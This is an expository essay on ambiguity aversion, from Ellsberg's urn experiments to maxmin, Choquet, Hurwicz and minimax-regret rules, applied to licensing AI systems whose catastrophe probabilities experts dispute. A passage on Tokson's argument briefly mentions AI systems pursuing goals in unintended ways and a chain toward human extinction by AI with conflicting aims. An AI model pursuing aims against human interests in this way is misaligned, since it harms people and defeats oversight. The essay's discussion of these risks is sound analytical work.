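# Ambiguity aversion and the regulation of AI risks that have no agreed probabilities

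## Risk, ambiguity and the Ellsberg experiment

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over comparable bets with unknown odds. Someone who stands to win $100 by drawing a red ball may choose an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one whose mix is undisclosed. The modern study of this preference began with Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which showed that many thoughtful people choose this way and that the standard theory of rational choice cannot account for it.

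Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, matters for AI regulation because governments have to decide which AI systems to allow, and on what terms, without agreed probabilities for the gravest harms or the largest benefits. The dislike could easily influence these decisions. Whether it should is a harder question, which depends on what exactly the dislike consists of and which principle of rational choice it violates.

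### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under ambiguity, the decision-maker can list the outcomes but cannot justify any single probability for them. Under ignorance, even the list is incomplete. A company that has run the same AI system on the same routine task ten thousand times has a good idea of its failure rate, so it faces a risk. Whether AI will contribute to a catastrophe within twenty years is ambiguous, because the two possible outcomes are clear but there is no agreement on their probabilities. Kinds of harm that nobody has yet imagined fall under ignorance.

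The American economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from ambiguity in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, a book about where business profits come from. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, which is why economists also call ambiguity "Knightian uncertainty". A firm can treat losses from failed ventures as one more cost if it knows how often they occur, but not if it has no idea of the frequency.

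Knight sorted probabilities by where the number comes from. The chance of throwing a six follows from the symmetry of the die. The chance that a building will burn down comes from records of similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has only an estimate, because the decision is too unusual to have an adequate group of similar cases. Knight thought these categories blended into one another, because nothing is completely unique. The first release of an AI system with new capabilities looks much more like the factory decision than the throw of a die.

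In the same year, the British economist John Maynard Keynes approached the problem through evidence. *A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921) separates the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, from its "weight", which depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes illustrated this with two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers; the other holds them in an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half in both cases, but that figure carries more weight for the first urn. Keynes was not sure that the idea had much practical significance.

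Sixteen years later, Keynes (1937) was more emphatic about the limits of calculation. In *The General Theory of Employment*, he contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote of the last three, "We simply do not know." People still have to act, and he observed that they generally behave as if they had done the calculation.

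Ambiguity comes in degrees. Under bounded uncertainty, the decision-maker can defend a range for the probability but has no grounds for favouring any one figure within it. For example, analysts might agree only that the chance of some disaster lies between 1% and 5%. Under pure uncertainty, the decision-maker cannot defend even a range. A range as narrow as 1.99% to 2% can be treated as a risk in practice, while one as wide as 1% to 99% is practically pure uncertainty.

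### Expected utility and the sure-thing principle

Economists' standard rule for choosing under risk is to maximise expected utility. The chooser gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good or bad it would be, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to license a new AI system. The system will either bring benefits worth 10 units or do harm worth −50, and refusing the licence is worth 0. If the chance of harm is 10%, the licence has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and the regulator should grant it. At 20%, the expected utility falls to −2 and the regulator should refuse. The decision changes when the chance of harm passes one in six. If the experts can say only that the chance is between 5% and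 40%, expected utility does not determine whether to grant the licence.

Building on work by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, the American statistician Leonard Savage argued that a probability need not come from dice or records, because an observer can infer it from choices. Anyone who would rather have a $100 prize depend on one event than on another shows that they think the first is more likely. Ellsberg illustrated the idea with a cricket match in which the throw of a die decides who bats first. Australia does if an ace comes up, and England does otherwise. Most people would happily bet on England and give good odds, although the economist George Shackle had maintained that nobody can meaningfully say who will bat first.

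Savage proved that if a person's preferences among bets satisfy a short list of postulates, exactly one set of probabilities fits those preferences, and the person chooses as though using it to maximise expected utility. He offered the postulates as standards that a reasonable person would want to meet. If he was right, the distinction between risk and ambiguity makes no difference to rational choice, because a rational person acts on definite probabilities however thin the evidence.

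Much of the argument depends on one postulate, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a person who would make the same choice whichever way an event turns out should make that choice even without knowing the outcome. Savage (1988), in *The sure-thing principle*, a reprint from his 1954 book, introduced it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

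It follows that if two options pay the same amount when some event occurs, that event gives no reason to prefer either of them. Changing the shared payment from nothing to $100 should therefore not change which option a person prefers. Most of the argument below relies on this principle, and Savage knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accepted so readily.

### Ellsberg's two urns

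Ellsberg's simpler test uses two urns, each with 100 balls. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other also holds only red and black balls, but the chooser does not know how many of each, and the number of red balls could be anything from 0 to 100. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the ball drawn is that colour and nothing otherwise.

Most people do not care whether they bet on red or black within a single urn. But when they choose between urns, most pick the one with known proportions for a bet on red and also for a bet on black.

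Let *p* be the probability such a person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red means that ½ > *p*. The probability of drawing black from the unknown urn is 1 − *p*, so preferring the known urn for black means that ½ > 1 − *p*, or *p* > ½. No value of *p* satisfies both conditions. Suspecting a trick doesn't explain the choices either, because someone who fears that the experimenter has left out the red balls should be eager to bet on black from the unknown urn.

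The minority who prefer the unknown urn for both colours face the same contradiction in reverse. Ellsberg reported that people still favoured the known urn, though slightly less strongly, after one red ball and one black had been drawn from the unknown one.

The choices that Ellsberg collected contradict Knight, who had imagined nearly the same situation forty years earlier. In Knight's example, one man knows the numbers of red and black balls in an urn and another does not. Knight concluded that the second man, if he had to bet, "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal". On that view, the unknown urn is as good as the 50–50 one, and Knight's own distinction makes no difference to a wager.

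### The three-colour urn

The more famous experiment uses one urn to test the sure-thing principle directly. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chooser faces two pairs of bets.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
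| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

People very often choose "red" over "black", but the same people choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". If R, B and Y are the probabilities of the colours, the first choice means that R > B. The second means that B + Y > R + Y, and subtracting Y from both sides gives B > R, which contradicts the first. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve conclude in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* that such behaviour cannot maximise expected utility under any subjective probabilities.

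The table also shows where the sure-thing principle fails. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same on yellow, nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second. The pairs are otherwise identical, so a person who prefers red in the first should prefer "red or yellow" in the second. People switch to "black or yellow" because adding yellow to the bet on black gives it known odds. Nobody knows how many balls are black or how many are yellow, but together they come to exactly 60. Adding yellow to the bet on red, which had known odds, makes its odds unknown.

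Simple pessimism does not explain the pattern. Each of the four bets pays either $0 or $100, so a person who looked only at the worst possible payoff would have no preference among them. Ellsberg described the choosers as mildly conservative, in that they do not expect the worst but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates imply.

Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting hypothetical bets to colleagues, many of them leading decision theorists. This was a good way to find out whether people who understood the axioms would correct themselves once they saw the conflict, but it cannot show how common the pattern is among other people. Some colleagues, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, never violated the axioms. Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, tended to violate them and felt guilty about it. Others, including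 Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, saw the contradiction and kept their choices. This makes it hard to dismiss the pattern as carelessness, though people can persist in a mistake.

Ellsberg thought the choosers were responding to the quality of their information: how much there is, what kind, how reliable it is, and how far the sources agree. Ambiguity in his sense can therefore be high even when information is plentiful, if that information conflicts. He gave the example of an American who has never heard of cricket. This person will probably bet as Savage's postulates require if a die decides who bats first, but may not if made to gamble heavily on who wins the match. Ellsberg expected similar behaviour towards the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent and the results of research and development.

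### Attitudes to ambiguity and attitudes to risk

A person is ambiguity averse if they prefer the bet with known odds in cases like these, ambiguity seeking if they prefer the bet with unknown odds, and ambiguity neutral if the difference does not affect their choice. Binmore and colleagues made these definitions measurable by changing the share of red balls in the three-colour urn. They looked for the share at which a person is indifferent between "red" and "black", and then for the share at which the same person is indifferent between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". (Their own version used white in place of yellow.)

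An ambiguity-neutral person switches at the same share in both pairs, though not necessarily at one third. Someone who believes that black balls are scarce might switch at one quarter in both, which is consistent with Savage's theory. An ambiguity-averse person switches at a lower share in the first pair than in the second, say 2/9 and 5/12, because they accept worse odds in both pairs in order to know what the odds are. Experiments with an urn that is one-third red have generally found that most people show this pattern, although Binmore and colleagues found it to be only a secondary effect in their own experiments.

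Ambiguity aversion differs from risk aversion, which is a preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average payoff. Anna is risk averse if she would sell a $100 bet on red from the 50–50 urn for $35, since the bet pays $50 on average. If she would also sell a bet on either colour from the unknown urn for $35, she is ambiguity neutral, because not knowing the odds doesn't lower her price. Ben wants the full $50 for a bet on the known urn, so he is not risk averse, but he is ambiguity averse because he would sell a bet on either colour from the unknown urn for $40. Read as probabilities, his prices give 40% to red and 40% to black, which add up to only 80%. Risk aversion cannot produce the Ellsberg pattern, because every bet in it has the same two prizes, and anyone who prefers $100 to nothing wants the better chance of winning.

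### The regulator's problem

A regulator deciding on an AI licence has a harder task than Ellsberg's colleagues did. The example above valued the system's benefits at 10 and put the chance of harm at 10%, but both figures were invented. The regulator does not know how likely the system is to do serious damage, or how likely it is to speed up medical research or raise incomes, or by how much. Refusing the licence has uncertain consequences too. Developers may carry on in another country, and nobody can confidently forecast what will happen to problems that the system might have helped to solve. If the prospects after refusal were well understood, like the odds in the 50–50 urn, an ambiguity-averse regulator would lean towards refusing. But the regulator may well be choosing between two urns of unknown contents, and in that case ambiguity aversion does not settle the choice.

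## Expert estimates of AI risk and how far they disagree

Experts do not agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Medians in recent surveys range from below 0.1% to about 50%, depending on who answers, what they count as a catastrophe and how the researchers phrase the question. If experts agreed, a regulator could treat the catastrophe as a risk and calculate expected utilities.

### The latest surveys

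The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, an account of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered for two imagined worlds. In one, AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts' median answers were:

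| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A median estimate does not show how much experts disagree. The median could be 10% because every expert answered 10%, or because their answers ranged from 0% to 90% with 10% in the middle.

The same experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Their median estimate was a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%.

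*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies added no new AI safeguards. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

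That is hard to compare with the LEAP experts' 1% by 2030 because the two groups were judging very different events. The LEAP threshold, a tenth of the world's population, is about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues set theirs at a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or a comparable intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy. AI could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025 alone.

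The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% average, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the researchers know the average answer, not how much the respondents agree. A panel of 272 people split evenly between 1% and 42% would have the same average and a narrower interval.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters spent months trying to predict accurately and to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but a quarter of them said 0.25% or less and another quarter said 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% (quoted in Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

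In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked 1,321 of them for the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and they may not have been typical.

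Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published human estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. An official who consulted several chatbots could easily conclude, mistakenly, that there is a consensus.

### Conflicting experts and uncertain experts

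Suppose one expert is confident that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and another is confident that it is 20%. At least one of them is badly wrong. Now suppose that both say the chance could be anything from 1% to 20%. They agree, but neither can offer a single figure. A summary that reports 10.5% in both cases hides this difference, which could matter to an insurer setting a premium. It also matters to a regulator, who can ask experts who disagree what evidence would change their minds, but cannot resolve uncertainty that the experts share by choosing a better adviser.

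*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in AI forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. This result covers all the questions the panel had been asked, so the split could differ for catastrophe alone. An expert's own uncertainty also doesn't always involve ambiguity. Someone who expects AI to score between 40% and 90% on a test may have a definite probability for every score in between.

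Surveys about extinction usually ask for one number, which makes it hard to detect ambiguity in an individual respondent's beliefs. Someone who thinks the probability is "between 1% and 20%" has to pick a figure, and in the results that figure looks just like a confident estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out why 22 forecasters disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%, more than 150 times lower. Discussion does not seem to close such gaps, since few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

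Differences in knowledge may explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI researchers have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates. But this does not show that studying the risks makes people's estimates more accurate, since those who already worry about a danger are more likely to read about it.

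### How wording moves the answers

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower question, the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The two medians therefore cannot both be right, although no one contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version.

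The format of the answer can matter far more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, highlights an experiment the institute published two years earlier. When college graduates were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they were asked for odds of "1 in X" and given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People with a settled probability in mind would not be swayed that much by the format. AI researchers are more used to working with numbers and may be less easily swayed, but their answers to the question about control show that they can be swayed too.

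Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the one with the 5% median. The audience's median fell in the 40% to 60% band. Its members had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk. But the organisers also asked more than two years later, added a qualification about "unimpeded" development, and had people pick a band instead of writing a number, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the audience itself.

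Even a clear answer can be misreported. In 2025 the institute asked LEAP members what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It corrected the text after critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. To combine the catastrophe forecasts in the two rows of the table above into one estimate, a regulator would need to know how likely each world is, and the 23% does not provide that.

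### How recent forecasts turned out

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was bolder than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous challenges in mathematics, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

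Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found that median forecasts for 2025 were close to the actual results on most of the benchmarks it examined.

All of this tests forecasts of what AI can do, and someone can misjudge the speed of progress but be right about the danger, or the reverse. The two are indirectly connected, because the LEAP experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 was five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. In their 2025 description of slow progress, AI would still rarely find new solutions to difficult problems at the end of 2030. AI has already gone well beyond that in mathematics, which is a reason to give the rapid row more weight. But the experts could still be wrong about how much danger rapid progress brings, and Todd's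 comparison doesn't test that.

### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and an estimate made without a method does not provide one. They consider three possible methods, much as Knight sorted probabilities by their origin. Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles human extinction through AI. Scientists estimate the chance of a devastating asteroid strike from physics and records of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and how people will govern it. The remaining method is personal judgement, which produces estimates that vary by orders of magnitude.

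Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could be long enough to justify trusting a forecaster's judgement. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million danger as 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet the two records would be hard to tell apart. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one forecast in a hundred is wrong, and by less than a percentage point.

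If the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster reports is ε, the average difference between the two forecasters' scores under a standard logarithmic scoring rule is of the order of ε². Random variation in their average scores over N forecasts is about √(0.1/N), and it must be much smaller than ε² before anyone can tell which forecaster is better. N must therefore be of the order of 1/ε⁴, which is about a hundred million forecasts when ε is 1%.

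Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. They accept that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, but set these aside because they place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI, and much of their case depends on that choice. As one reader commented under the essay, the same uncertainty should make them less confident in their own claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction.

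They recommend government policies that suit a range of possible estimates and would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be negligible. The commenter replied that such policies should also be good enough if the danger turns out to be high.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a 2024 article for the legal website Lawfare, the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that governments routinely regulate without precise probabilities, as they have done for climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. When a new technology carries a real chance of catastrophe, he favours choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which doesn't require an exact probability.

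Tokson also denies that experts invent their estimates from nothing. Extinction through AI would require several things to happen, and each has some precedent. AI would have to become far more capable than humans, and it already beats them at chess and Go. It would have to pursue aims that conflict with human interests, and developers have already built systems that pursued their goals in unintended ways. Humans would then have to die out, as many species have after a more capable one arrived. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives an estimate for the whole, provided that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened:

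P(extinction) = P(superhuman AI) × P(conflicting aims, given superhuman AI) × P(extinction, given both)

Breaking the problem up like this shows where two people disagree, but it does not make the answer precise. If an expert can say only that each of the three probabilities lies between 10% and 90%, their product can be anything from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson also relies on a claim that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a majority gave an estimate that high only when asked about loss of control, and that majority was 51%.

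Tokson is right that a lack of probabilities is not in itself a reason to leave AI unregulated. The dispute is over costly restrictions, which Tokson would sometimes allow without a defensible probability estimate and Narayanan and Kapoor would not.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus also argued that numerical forecasts show who has predicted AI progress accurately, and that policymakers can use them alongside qualitative scenarios. This is a good argument for forecasting events whose outcomes will soon be known, but a much weaker one for estimating the risk of extinction, because nobody will be able to score those estimates.

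### Writing disasters down and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular procedure for combining scenarios and numbers. The procedure is modelled on an exercise in which the US government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an attack that has never happened. In one example, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The instructions give the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so an insurer can work out which properties and workers it covers in the affected area.

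Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into three classes: those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. An event leaves the unimagined class when someone writes it down as a scenario, and it joins the observed class if it happens. Events never move back in their model because nobody forgets what they have seen or loses what they have written, though real institutions sometimes do.

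In each round, an agency writes a detailed scenario, such as one in which a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, then estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these figures with estimates for disasters that have already occurred and publishes the result. Because the underwriters work independently of the scenario writers, they should be less likely to overestimate an event's probability just because the scenario is vivid.

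If a type of disaster happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ, it adds λ × ξ to the expected annual loss. An analyst who never writes scenarios still has a probability π of thinking of it, and so leaves out (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. Suppose underwriters expect a certain kind of AI-caused power failure once a century, at a cost of $50 billion, which adds $500 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it unprompted will underestimate the total by $400 million a year on average.

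The weak point is λ, because underwriters have no record of past events from which to calculate it. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same difficulty with extinction forecasts. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the estimated losses but assume that they average out to zero. If the underwriters share a bias, further rounds will not remove it. Writing a scenario therefore ends ignorance of an event, but its probability usually remains ambiguous.

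The total danger has observed, imagined and unimagined parts, and the procedure can estimate only the first two. Each new scenario removes something from the unimagined part, but nobody knows how large that part was to begin with, and new AI capabilities may keep adding to it. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what is left. A regulator therefore cannot treat the estimated total as an upper limit on the harm that AI could do, however many scenarios it includes.

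## How decision models turn a range of probabilities into a choice

When experts disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, a regulator can calculate only a range of expected utilities for each option, rather than a single value. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing between options using these ranges. Two regulators who have the same evidence and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can reach different decisions because they follow different rules.

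The difficulty also arises with common risks. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his chance of developing heart disease on five medical websites. The answers range from 25% to 53%, partly because the researchers chose different data, variables and methods. In economics, a "prior" is a probability distribution that someone holds before new evidence arrives. The smoker has a set of priors, none of which he can rule out.

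### Allow, stage or ban

Suppose experts agree only that the chance *p* of a new AI system causing a catastrophe lies between 0.1% and 5%. The regulator can allow the system, ban it, or permit a staged release to a limited number of supervised users. A staged release brings smaller benefits but limits the damage if the system is dangerous.

| Option | Value without a catastrophe | Value with a catastrophe | Expected utility | At *p* = 0.1% | At *p* = 5% |
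|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −1,900 | 100 − 2000*p* | 98 | 0 |
| Staged release | 60 | −440 | 60 − 500*p* | 59.5 | 35 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These values are invented, and they leave out the benefit of anything the regulator might learn about *p* from a staged release.

If the regulator knew *p*, allowing the system would be best below 2.67%, a staged release would be best between 2.67% and 12%, and a ban would be best above 12%. The experts' range includes values on both sides of 2.67%, but a ban is worse than a staged release throughout the range. The dispute is therefore between allowing the system and staging its release.

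The regulator could give the two ends of the range equal weight. Allowing the system is then worth 49 on average and a staged release 47.25, so the regulator narrowly prefers to allow it. But equal weights are hard to justify. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, nothing distinguishes red from black, which is a reason to treat them alike. Most real problems have no such symmetry. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that someone who knows little about the climate cannot just assign a 50% chance to warming of at least four degrees, because the same reasoning would give 50% for at least five degrees.

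The AI regulator has the same problem. If every percentage between 0.1% and 5% is equally likely to be right, the average chance of catastrophe is 2.55%. The same range can be written as 1 in N, with N between 20 and 1,000. If every value of N is equally likely to be right, the average chance is only 0.4%, and allowing the system scores higher, by 92 to 58. Both calculations treat the possibilities equally, and the regulator has no obvious reason to prefer one scale to the other.

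### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that the decision-maker keep the whole set of priors and judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. The value of an option *f* is

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where C is the set of priors and E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of *f* if the prior P is correct. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest V, hence the name "maxmin expected utility". In the example, the lowest expected utilities are 0 for allowing the system, 35 for a staged release and 0 for a ban. The regulator chooses a staged release.

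Maxmin expected utility accounts for the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. People usually prefer betting on "red", where the lowest chance of winning is one third, to betting on "black", where it is zero. They also usually prefer "black or yellow", where the lowest chance is two thirds, to "red or yellow", where it is one third.

The rule requires a weaker version of the independence axiom, which is closely related to Savage's sure-thing principle. In a mixture, a coin or other device with known odds decides which of two options will count. The full axiom requires that if you prefer *f* to *g*, you also prefer a mixture of *f* and a third option *h* to a mixture of *g* and *h* in the same proportions.

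Ellsberg's unknown urn shows why an ambiguity-averse person might object. Such a person may regard a bet on red and a bet on black as equally good, yet prefer the first once each is mixed, by a coin toss, with the bet on black. Mixing red with black gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, because the two bets hedge each other. Mixing black with black is the same as betting on black, so the chance of winning is still unknown.

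Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore required independence only when *h* is a constant option, an axiom they called "certainty-independence". A constant option's prospects do not depend on the unknown facts, so it cannot hedge against them. A second axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. They proved that anyone who satisfies these two axioms, along with standard requirements such as transitivity, chooses as if applying maxmin to some set of priors, and that only one closed, convex set fits the choices.

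In the AI example, allowing the system and staging its release both become less attractive as *p* rises, so the worst prior for each is 5%. A maxmin regulator therefore makes the same choice as an expected utility maximiser who is convinced that *p* is 5%. An observer who saw only this choice could not tell whether the regulator was averse to ambiguity or pessimistic. Nehring (2016) argues more generally that such theorems compactly redescribe a class of choices but cannot by themselves reveal the beliefs or motives behind them.

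The difference appears when some options are more valuable if AI is dangerous. Suppose the regulator could ban the system and also pay for defences against similar ones built abroad, and that this option is worth 1000*p* − 10. Its worst prior is 0.1%, at which it is worth −9, so a maxmin regulator would prefer the plain ban, which is worth 0. An expected utility maximiser would prefer the defences at any *p* above 1%. The maxmin regulator judges the release of AI as if the danger were 5% and the defences as if it were 0.1%, so ambiguity aversion does not always mean acting as if the danger were high.

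### Choquet expected utility

David Schmeidler had already developed another model, which he first presented in 1982. He objected that standard theory gives people no way to express how confident they are in a probability, a concern close to the one behind Keynes's two urns. In his model, the numbers that measure a person's willingness to bet on an event and on its opposite can add up to less than 100%. Mathematicians call such a set of numbers a "capacity".

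The regulator might assign 95% to "no catastrophe" and 0.1% to "catastrophe", which are the lowest probabilities in the experts' range. These add up to 95.1%. An ordinary expected value would leave the other 4.9% unused, so Schmeidler borrowed a different kind of average from the French mathematician Gustave Choquet. With two possible outcomes, it is

V(f) = ν(better)·u(better) + [1 − ν(better)]·u(worse)

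where ν(better) is the capacity of the event that produces the better outcome. The missing 4.9% goes to whichever outcome is worse for the option in question. Allowing the system is worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,900) = 0, and a staged release is worth 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × (−440) = 35. These are the maxmin values again.

Schmeidler's key axiom keeps independence only for options that cannot hedge one another because none does better in a situation where another does worse. Allowing the system and staging its release meet this condition, since a catastrophe is bad for both, but allowing the system and paying for the defences do not.

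The Choquet and maxmin models often coincide. If a Choquet decision-maker is averse to uncertainty in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense, there is a set of priors for which maxmin gives the same values. But a Choquet decision-maker can also be ambiguity seeking, which the maxmin model rules out. Maxmin can handle information that no capacity can express, such as knowing only that, if AI causes a disaster, a cyberattack is at least twice as likely as a pandemic.

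### Weighing the best case against the worst

Looking only at the worst prior strikes many people as too gloomy. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who suggested using the minimum over a set of priors as early as 1951, also gave his name to a compromise between the worst case and the best:

V(f) = w·(lowest expected utility) + (1 − w)·(highest expected utility)

The weight *w* on the worst case runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a maxmin decision-maker. Allowing the system is worth 98(1 − *w*), and a staged release is worth 59.5 − 24.5*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.52, so a regulator allows the system if *w* is below that value and chooses a staged release if it is above.

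The threshold is 0.52 because a weight of 0.52 on 5% and 0.48 on 0.1% gives an average of about 2.67%, the probability, calculated earlier, at which the two options are equally good. At *w* = 0.5, the Hurwicz rule gives the same values as equal weights on the two ends of the range.

The Hurwicz rule satisfies certainty-independence but not, in general, uncertainty aversion. A mixture that improves the worst case can also worsen the best case, and a sufficiently optimistic person will dislike it. The rule also depends only on the extremes, so it gives the same result whether 19 out of 20 experts say 0.1% or 5%, as long as the range stays the same.

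### Minimax regret

A regulator might worry less about a bad result than about having missed a much better one. The regret of an option at a given *p* is the difference between its expected utility and that of the best available option. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest:

R(f) = max over p of [highest expected utility available at p − expected utility of f at p]

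Allowing the system has a maximum regret of 35, which occurs at 5%, where a staged release would have been worth 35 and allowing is worth nothing. A staged release has a maximum regret of 38.5, which occurs at 0.1%, where allowing would have been worth 98 and staging is worth 59.5. A ban has a maximum regret of 98. The regulator therefore allows the system, because that option has the smallest maximum regret.

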